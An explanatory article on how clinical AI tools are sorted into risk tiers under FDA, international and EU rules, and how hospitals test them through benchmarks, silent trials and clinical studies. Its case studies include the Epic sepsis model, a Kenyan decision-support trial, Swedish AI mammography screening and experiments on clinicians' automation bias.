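| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Software "informs" care if it adds background, such as a list of treatment options. It "drives" care if it guides the next step, for example by detecting early signs of a disease. The last column covers information that someone will use immediately or soon to treat or diagnose a patient.

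The forum also considered who can check the output. If lay people use the software for a serious condition without specialist support, the condition counts as critical. This rule resembles the presumption about patients that the Chamber opposes, and regulators agreed on it long before generative AI.

The international categories differ from the FDA's grid in two ways. They have no separate category for software that acts alone, so a program that displays a diagnosis and a program that starts the treatment can fall in the same one. They also depend on how ill the patient is, while the FDA's grid depends on the consequences of a wrong output. General information about diet for a patient with advanced cancer could be in the international Category II because the disease is critical, but it might rank near the bottom of the FDA's grid.

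The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. The class is IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent assessor must examine any device in Class IIa or higher before it is sold.

The EU AI Act of 2024 builds on those classes. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment. Most AI for diagnosis or treatment is therefore high-risk, whether it classifies skin rashes or adjusts insulin doses. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act names automation bias as something overseers must be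 able to guard against.

The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 August 2028. For emergency triage systems, which the Act separately lists as high-risk, the agreed date is 2 December 2027. Medical device law continues to regulate clinical AI in the meantime.

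### Five tools in one hospital

Many hospitals use only three risk tiers: low, moderate and high. Under one workable rule, a use is low-risk if errors would waste time or money and someone will notice them before a patient is hurt. It is moderate-risk if an error could contribute to harm, but a clinician with enough time and information checks the output before it takes effect. It is high-risk if an error could cause serious harm that is rapid or permanent, or if the software changes treatment without a clinician authorising each case.

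The table applies this rule to five tools. The sepsis alert warns that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and the insulin tool advises people at home on their dose of long-acting insulin.

| Tool | Worst realistic error | Tier | Evidence before use | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduling, which books routine visits by itself | A patient with urgent symptoms waits three weeks | Low | Trial run on past requests, including some that mention symptoms | Sampled audit; any mention of symptoms goes to staff |
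| Note drafting | The note omits an allergy, and another doctor relies on it months later | Moderate | Comparison of drafts with recordings, counting omissions as well as false statements | The clinician approves each note |
| Sepsis alert | No alert sounds, and treatment starts hours late | High | Silent running on the hospital's own patients, then a study of whether alerts improve care | A clinician decides on each alert; staff keep checking patients without one |
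| Prescription renewal, sent without approval | A patient keeps taking a drug that has become dangerous | High | Clinicians' decisions on a large number of renewals, including records with missing results | Approval before action at first; hard stops for missing or abnormal tests |
| Insulin dosing | Blood sugar falls dangerously low overnight | High | A trial in patients that counts episodes of low blood sugar | A clinician approves each change; low readings stop any increase |

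Scheduling software stays in the low-risk tier only because staff handle anyone who mentions symptoms. Otherwise, the software would be deciding how long a sick person can wait, and the hospital should treat it as triage.

The sepsis alert is high-risk even though it is assistive. A clinician can check an alert by examining the patient, but when the software misses a case, there is no alert to check. Supervision therefore has to include patients the software never flagged.

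Software that renews prescriptions is moderate-risk if a doctor opens each case and has the relevant results, and higher-risk if no doctor approves the renewal. Without approval, the risk also depends on the drug. Wrongly renewing a moisturising cream is a nuisance, but wrongly renewing lithium, a mood stabiliser that becomes toxic just above the effective dose, can damage the kidneys and brain. A hospital could reasonably place some drugs in a lower tier and exclude others from the programme.

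The insulin entry covers only advice on a long-acting dose, which patients may follow for days. An automated pump that measures glucose every few minutes and adjusts the insulin flow is a different use. It acts more independently, but it can also detect and correct dosing errors much sooner.

Other schemes would sort the same five tools differently. The placements below apply the published rules to typical versions of the tools, and a regulator could place a particular product differently. The FDA wrote its grid for generative AI, but the axes also apply to prediction models, including many sepsis alerts.

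| Tool | Hospital tier | FDA grid | International category | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduling | Low | Probably not a device | None | Not high-risk |
| Note drafting | Moderate | Usually not a device | None | Usually not high-risk |
| Sepsis alert | High | Action-directing, severe | III | High-risk |
| Prescription renewal without approval | High | Fully autonomous; consequence depends on the drug | II or III for blood pressure tablets | Probably high-risk |
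| Insulin dosing | High | Action-directing, severe | III, or IV without professional support | High-risk |

The schemes agree most on the insulin tool and the sepsis alert. They disagree most on note drafting, which device law mostly does not cover, even though an error in a note can harm a patient. A hospital that tested only regulated devices would never check whether its AI scribe leaves allergies out of notes.

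Even "drafting" covers more than one kind of use. In 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough designation to two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. The designation speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. Unlike a scribe, these tools interpret an image, so their drafts contain medical findings that no person has yet made.

### How a tier goes wrong

Committees often assign a tool to a risk tier by the kind of document it produces. Suppose a hospital buys software that summarizes long patient records on one page for referrals. The software doesn't produce recommendations, so the committee classes it as administrative and skips clinical testing. One summary leaves out a patient's severe reaction to penicillin. A doctor at the next clinic sees no allergy in the summary and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

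That summary would be non-directive on the FDA's activity axis, but it could have fatal consequences. Crowell advises companies to reassess documentation and administrative tools that also generate clinical content. Hospitals can do the same by asking what the next reader will do with the output. If that reader will use it to prescribe, the summary belongs at least in the moderate tier, and testers should check it for omissions.

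A chatbot can move into a higher risk tier during a conversation. Suppose a man asks about the side effects of his blood thinner, and the chatbot gives him general information. He mentions that he bruises easily, and it explains that bruising can mean the dose is too high. Then he asks whether to skip tonight's tablet, and it replies that missing one dose is usually fine. Each answer goes slightly further than the last, but the chatbot has moved from describing a drug to directing treatment. If he takes the drug because he has a mechanical heart valve, a missed dose could contribute to a clot.

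The FDA is considering assessing such chatbots over realistic conversations rather than single answers. For a hospital, that means setting the tier by the most directive reply the chatbot is likely to give. A hospital that wants a lower tier has to prevent such replies, for instance by making the chatbot refer any question about changing a dose to a nurse instead of answering it. It then has to test whether this still works when a patient asks indirectly.

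Agents that carry out chains of actions raise a similar problem. An agent might read a discharge letter, choose a follow-up interval, book the visit and cancel an appointment that looks like a duplicate. Each step resembles office work, but if the agent misreads "two weeks" as "two months", the cancelled appointment may have been the patient's only other chance to see a doctor in time. The FDA asks in its paper how chains of related actions should affect oversight. Until it has an answer, a hospital can place the whole chain in the risk tier of its most harmful realistic result.

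A correctly classified task can become dangerous when the patient gets sicker. Renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets is routine for someone whose condition is stable. But if the same person has been vomiting for three days, the tablets can lower their blood pressure too far and injure their kidneys. A tier based only on the software, the drug and the autonomy level would be the same in both cases.

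### Tiers that change with the patient's state

The risk tier can instead depend on the patient's condition. In heart failure, for example, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body. Many patients take a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid through the kidneys. Too low a dose leaves them breathless, while too high a dose can dehydrate them and disturb the potassium levels that keep the heartbeat regular. Patients often weigh themselves every morning because sudden weight gain usually means fluid is building up.

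Suppose a clinic lets software adjust the diuretic between visits. It could write its rules around the patient's state, with thresholds that its own cardiologists choose:

- While weight is steady, symptoms are unchanged and recent blood tests are normal, the software may make small dose changes within fixed limits.
- If the patient gains more than 2 kg in three days or reports more breathlessness, the software may only propose a change, and a clinician must approve it.
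- If the patient faints, has very low blood pressure or has a dangerous potassium result, a hard stop blocks any change and the case goes to a clinician at once.

The software has bounded autonomy when a patient is stable and assists clinicians when the patient is deteriorating. Under a fixed tier, the clinic would have to either make clinicians approve every small change for stable patients or let software treat patients who are deteriorating.

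This arrangement depends on knowing the patient's state, so missing information should move the patient to closer supervision. Someone who has not stepped on the scale for a week may have forgotten, but may also be too ill to stand. Keeping the check on the patient's state separate from the software that chooses the dose also helps, because a single model that uses the same wrong weight for both can give a harmful dose and classify the patient as stable. A clinician should decide when a patient returns to the less supervised state. Otherwise, one good reading could reduce supervision too soon.

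The check itself also needs testing. Suppose the clinic has 500 patients and 20 of them deteriorate in an ordinary week. A check that recognises 90 percent of those cases would miss two patients, and the software would keep changing their treatment unsupervised. In a week of widespread flu, 60 might deteriorate. The check would miss six, and clinicians would have 54 urgent cases to review instead of 18, probably while some colleagues were off sick. A clinic staffed for an ordinary week will have too few clinicians during such an outbreak.

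## Testing a tool, from silent running to trials in patient care

Once a hospital has placed a use in a risk tier, it has to gather the evidence. It usually starts with tests that cost little and put no patient at risk, and ends with studies that take months and expose people to the tool's mistakes. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026, which proposed the two-axis grid, also outlines a sequence of tests for devices that use generative AI. Developers would first benchmark the device by scoring it on standard test cases away from the clinic, then choose among five kinds of what the agency calls clinical confirmation. Crowell likens the benchmarks to a doctor's board exams and clinical confirmation to supervised practice.

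Formal guidance may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, but key guidance followed only years later. But hospitals can use the sequence now, and most of it also works for prediction models.

### Benchmarking

The FDA lists ten elements that benchmarks could cover. A developer would pick the ones that fit the device's purpose and risk. The table lists the elements as given by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers through FDA review, with an added example of a test for each.

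| Group | Element | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | A patient describes indigestion, then sweating and arm pain; testers count the messages before the tool urges emergency care |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A user pushes a blood pressure tool to recommend antibiotics; refusing legitimate questions also counts as failure |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | Guidelines disagree, and a confident answer fails |
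| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | The right drug for most people is unsafe in pregnancy |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | The tool must ask a follow-up question before it settles on a diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | A child's dose depends on weight, and the record gives the weight as 700 kg |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | A patient with little schooling must be able to follow the advice |
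| Generalisability | Consistency | Testers submit the same case ten times in different words |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Testers vary the patient's dialect, age and literacy |
| Agents only | Safe conduct of multi-step tasks | A record lookup fails, and the agent should notice and stop before an irreversible action |

Developers would have to test the finished device, because a good score for the language model inside it is weak evidence of how well the product works. The law firm WSGR notes that prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails and the user interface can all change performance. Two products might use the same model, but if one retrieves an outdated dosing guideline, only that one will give outdated doses.

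The developer would also fix the scoring method and the pass mark beforehand, and use graders who are independent of both the developer and the company behind the model. A grader could be another language model if it is equally independent. Innolitics favours this because it is cheaper. Experts might grade 1,000 reports, and a language model trained on their judgements would grade the rest. However, the grader may make the same mistakes as the device and so mark them as correct. Clinicians therefore need to recheck a random sample of the grades, including the passes.

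Public benchmarks have further weaknesses. A model's training data may have included the questions, so that it reproduces answers instead of working them out. If every product scores near the maximum, the test no longer separates good products from poor ones. The cases may also differ greatly from a particular hospital's patients. As one remedy, the FDA is considering having independent organisations hold test sets that developers cannot see.

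Even a sound benchmark can mislead if people look only at the average. Suppose a triage chatbot answers 980 of 1,000 cases correctly, for a score of 98 percent. If the set includes 30 emergencies and 15 of the chatbot's errors are among them, it gets half of the most urgent cases wrong.

### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can't show how a device performs with real users and workflows. Innolitics lists the five kinds of clinical confirmation in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The FDA's term for silent running is shadow deployment.

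| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The tool processes past patients' records | Accuracy on real cases, including rare ones | Whether the tool works on live data |
| Silent running | The tool processes live data and staff do not see the output | Accuracy on current patients; faults in the data supply | Any effect on clinicians or patients |
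| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | How the tool handles a conversation | How people who are ill or frightened will use it |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases | Whether the output meets a professional standard | Whether patients do better |
| Prospective study | People use the tool and researchers follow what happens | Effects on decisions and, in a large enough study, on patients | Very rare harms; the effect of a later version |

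Retrospective evaluation is quick because the outcomes are already known, but old records can give a tool information it would not have had at the time. For example, a record may list a blood test result under 8 a.m., when the sample was taken, even though the result arrived at 11. A model tested on that record could use the result to "predict" trouble at 9, which it could not have done on the ward.

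Silent running removes this advantage. It works for a risk score, which needs nothing from the patient, but not for a chatbot that takes a medical history, because what the patient says next depends on what the chatbot just asked. Actors can play the patients instead. They can also repeat the same scenario with several versions of the product and portray dangerous situations without putting anyone in danger.

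When clinicians adjudicate a tool's answers, the result depends heavily on the standard they use. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA mentions using either the consensus of a qualified panel or the performance of a median clinician. If a panel would handle 95 percent of cases well and a median clinician 85 percent, a tool that handles 90 percent well would pass only the second test. WSGR reports that the agency is also asking whether to compare devices with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. That comparison would favour tools for places with few doctors, but it would be fair only if the tool is really used there and doesn't replace better care elsewhere.

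According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study, and it has asked how developers should justify their choice. Lenz thinks the methods are reasonable and have precedents among other devices, and expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the hard part.

### How to run a silent trial

*The silent trial* describes a model that estimates whether an infant's hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, results from a blockage. Its developers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 on live patients.

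The developers found that the new infants differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the format of the images had changed. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-trial data. No infant's care had depended on the faulty predictions.

Silent trials have no standard protocol. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed tools, notes that terms and reporting vary and that there is no formal guidance. The steps below use a hospital sepsis alert as an example, but most apply to any tool that can run unseen.

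The hospital records the exact model, alert threshold and data connections, and changes none of them during the trial. For a language model, it also keeps the prompt the same and asks the vendor not to switch to a newer model. If something has to change, the hospital should analyze the results from before and after the change separately.

Testers should log each run as it happens, recording the input as the tool received it, the output, the time and the version. Staff often correct records later, so a log reconstructed afterwards may contain better data than the tool had. The log should also include failures to produce any output, because a tool that gives no score for one patient in ten can look accurate if the analysis leaves those patients out.

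**Reviewers should compare the outputs with later outcomes.** At Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, a model predicted how long heart patients would stay. Researchers hid the predictions from clinicians for six months and compared them with the actual stays. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* gives results for 1,052 admissions at monthly intervals, so readers can spot a decline partway through. Length of stay is easy to check, but to check a sepsis alert, the hospital has to choose a definition of sepsis that does not depend on the alert. Reviewers should also read the records of some patients whom neither the tool nor the doctors flagged, because otherwise a case that both missed will count as a success.

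Checking how well a tool works for different groups of patients takes more patients than hospitals may expect. If sepsis occurs in about 3 percent of stays, a trial needs roughly 6,000 stays to include 200 cases. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients would then have about 20 cases. If the tool catches 12 of the 20, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere between about 40 and 80 percent. The hospital can run the trial for longer or pool results with other hospitals, but the lack of a clear difference between groups doesn't prove that the tool works equally well for everyone. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also proposes tests with deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans badly distorted by metal implants.

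**Set the pass criteria in advance.** Otherwise, a committee that has already spent money on a tool may decide that whatever it scored is good enough. For the sepsis alert, the criteria might be:

- The tool flags at least 60 percent of sepsis cases before clinicians start treatment.
- At least one alert in five is correct.
- Sensitivity in every large patient group is within ten points of the overall figure.
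- The tool produces a score for at least 99 percent of eligible patients.

With 200 cases in 6,000 stays, a tool that only just met the first two would catch 120 cases and raise 600 alerts, 480 of them false. The nurses who would answer those alerts should help set the figures. Lenz complains that the FDA does not discuss how developers should set acceptance criteria. A hospital can start by measuring how often its staff miss sepsis or treat it late, since a tool that finds only the cases they already catch adds little.

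Hospitals often run a silent trial for a fixed period. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* looked at models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate, and found silent evaluations lasting from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. It is safer to run the trial until it has recorded enough cases, because two weeks may be long enough for a common event but far too short for a rare one.

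A silent trial can also help a hospital choose a tool's settings. One evaluation in England's National Health Service ran a chest X-ray tool without showing radiologists its output, and *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that the results informed both the tool's configuration and its safety documents. But a hospital that picks the threshold with the best results on its trial data needs a second run on new patients, because those results may be partly due to chance.

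The hospital must also decide what to do if a reviewer finds that the tool was right about a patient and the doctors were wrong. A reviewer who reads the log after discharge is too late to help a patient with sepsis, but if an X-ray showed a possible cancer, a phone call some weeks later could still save the patient's life. The protocol should specify who is responsible for calling, and the analysts should mark the case, because from then on the tool has influenced care.

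### What a silent trial leaves open

Clinicians don't see the tool's output during a silent trial, so the trial can measure how the tool performs but not how it affects care. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge clinical AI by patient outcomes, as they would any other intervention, and that silent trials serve the narrower purpose of measuring how a model behaves under real conditions.

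A sepsis alert that passes its silent trial could still work poorly in patient care. It might arrive only ten minutes before the doctor would have ordered antibiotics anyway. Nurses might get so many false alerts that they stop opening them. Or doctors might prescribe antibiotics in response to false alerts, which can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria.

Accuracy can also appear to change once people see a tool's output. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the analysis will count the useful alert as false.

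The review of deterioration models found that only half of the groups had run a small-scale trial in patient care, but these included every group that reported fewer hospital deaths. Among the groups that reported fewer deaths, the trials lasted about ten months on average, and three-quarters had also run a silent evaluation. This link doesn't prove that trials make tools safer, since a hospital that never ran one would have had more trouble showing that deaths fell.

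### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that calculates a risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published one in 2021. They went back over 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the results were poor:

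- Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them. Its sensitivity was 33 percent.
- It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total. About 12 percent of these alerts were correct.
- It identified 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time. That is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

The last figure best reflects what the model could have added, because in most of the stays where it was right, clinicians had already started treatment in time.

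The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, the researcher Karandeep Singh attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

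The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) later reported another possible problem. Researchers suspected that the model relied partly on data that reflects what doctors already think. For example, when a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score. A retrospective test would then count the score as the model's prediction, even though it in effect repeated the doctor's judgment.

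Epic released a second version in 2022. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The hospitals switched their alerts to the new version and kept the old one running silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

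| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 1, four health systems | Version 2, four health systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 60% (set by the researchers) |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 12% | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The first column uses a different definition of sepsis, so only the other two can be compared fairly. Version 2 was better at every site, but at least three in four flagged visits were still false alarms. The burden looks even heavier if one counts every score above the threshold and asks whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, because staff would then have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

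The threshold needed to reach 60 percent sensitivity also differed widely, at 14 for one site and 37 for another. A hospital that copied the threshold of 37 from another site could miss many more cases than it expected. Depending on the site, the researchers also excluded between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases, for which the model gave no dependable warning because it is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count.

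The new alerts were visible during the study, which may have made them look more accurate than they were. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers did not examine whether fewer patients died.

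*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also found that several of Epic's prediction tools had lower and more variable accuracy in outside tests than in the company's own. A spokesperson for Epic told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that most of those tests were of first-generation models and that Epic already advises customers to validate locally. But old versions can stay in use for years. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

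### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its patient records. As the officer types, a language model from OpenAI reads the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and red means a potentially serious mistake. The officer can read the explanation and then accept, adapt or ignore the advice.

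Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool in about 40,000 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support (2025)* reports that officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. At Penda's size, that would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. The result depended on an active effort to get officers to use the tool. These figures measure errors in clinicians' work, and many illnesses in primary care get better even after a mistake.

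In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the tool would still know it when treating the next patient.

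The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not show a benefit for patients. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it,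 while another supplied 90 with it and 585 without.

Clinicians' recorded decisions did improve. Physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and with AI Consult the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. Some of this improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. Antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever did not change, but spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient. Running the language model cost about 4 cents.

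The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious category. They judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4 percent. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases.

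The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent, which few tools in primary care could achieve. Follow-up was also short, at 14 days. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. If she had missed it, the infant might have seemed well throughout the follow-up period.

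The trial used GPT-4o, which newer models now outperform. A current model would probably give better advice, but better advice alone would not make officers follow it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, but there are too few radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce the number of readings. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

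Radiologists still read every mammogram and made the diagnosis, but no one had to approve the choice between one reader and two. That sorting step was therefore at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale.

*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, published by ecancer, cites early results showing 44 percent less work reading mammograms and 29 percent more cancers found at screening. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose as their main outcome interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. If screening with AI and fewer readings missed dangerous tumours, many of them would later be diagnosed as interval cancers.

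*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with AI or to the usual two readers.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

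The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen beforehand, in this case 20 percent. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the 12 percent reduction in later diagnoses that ecancer reports could easily be due to chance.

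The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant and did not come with more false alarms. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), although Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively. Together with the lower workload, these results make a good case for this way of screening. They don't show that it reduces deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years to establish, or that software could do the screening without any radiologist.

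### Why accuracy, behaviour and outcomes need separate measurement

An accurate tool can have a small effect on patients because it misses some errors, clinicians don't act on every flag, and some patients would recover without a change in care. In a made-up example, 400 of 10,000 clinic visits contain a serious error, and a tool flags 300 of them. Clinicians change their plan in 150 of the flagged visits, but 120 of those patients would have recovered anyway, so the tool prevents 30 treatment failures. If treatment would otherwise fail for 2 percent of patients, the tool lowers the rate to 1.7 percent.

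A test of accuracy would show a sensitivity of 75 percent, and a study of behaviour would show that clinicians acted on half of the correct alerts. Both results would be correct, but neither would show how few patients benefited. A trial would need about 95,000 patients to detect the fall in treatment failures reliably, under the Kenyan trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering. A trial of 10,000 would probably find no significant difference, and a hospital might wrongly conclude that the tool has no effect.

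Measuring each step also shows what to fix. If the tool misses most errors, it needs better data or a better model. If it finds them but clinicians don't respond, a more accurate model may not help, but fewer and better-timed alerts might. If clinicians respond but patients do no better, the tool may be correcting mistakes that rarely matter.

Most hospitals can't enrol 95,000 patients, but they can choose an outcome that is common and closely tied to the decision the tool supports. Interval cancers suited MASAI because they depend heavily on how well someone read the mammogram, whereas recovery from a fever depends on many other things, including whether the patient takes the medicine. For the insulin tool, a hospital could count episodes of low blood sugar, which matter to patients and happen often enough to compare. For the sepsis alert, it could measure the time to antibiotics, as long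 as it also counts antibiotics given to patients without an infection.

The results also apply only to the arrangement tested. In Kenya, officers could refuse the 4 percent of advice in serious alerts that reviewers considered unsafe or inappropriate, but they also did not follow a good deal of sound advice. A tool acting alone would have carried out the sound and unsound advice alike, and the trial cannot show whether patients would have been better or worse off.

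## Whether clinicians' review catches AI errors

Requiring clinicians to approve an AI's output before it is acted on protects patients only if the clinicians notice when the output is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians advice with known errors, and by comparing doctors who use AI with AI working alone. Clinicians in these studies accepted much of the wrong advice and disregarded some of the correct advice.

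### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, and some AI outputs take much longer to check than others. When software marks a possible growth during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at the spot, but checking a diagnosis proposed by software takes about as much thought as working one out from scratch. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea directly.

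The reviewer also needs information that the AI didn't use. A doctor who approves the lisinopril renewal using only the record the software reads will not find the high potassium result, however long the review takes. A phone call to the patient might reveal it. Reviewing the same image as the AI can have the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and then saw an AI's assessment. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on who did the scan, and the operators' decisions about biopsies were no more accurate after they saw its output. An operator who captures a poor view gives the software bad input and then has only that view to check the output against.

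A reviewer needs skill to recognise a plausible mistake. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, researchers gave physicians and medical students made-up AI advice about ear infections. Wrong advice misled the students most. The effect shrank with experience, and physicians with at least 11 years of practice showed no automation bias on the study's measure.

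Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the AI's recommendation. A nurse who has to find a senior doctor first will reject fewer recommendations, and so will a doctor whose manager counts every rejection as a delay.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians and planted serious errors in the recommendations this group received for three of the six cases.

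*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given wrong advice in three of six cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given unaltered recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent. After adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores averaged 14 points across all six cases. If the wrong advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the AI training helped, but wrong advice clearly still lowered the trained physicians' scores.

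Clinicians sometimes accept AI recommendations they distrust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment with mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall but more when it was right. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, which may be why they did better.

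The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious they looked, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

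| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

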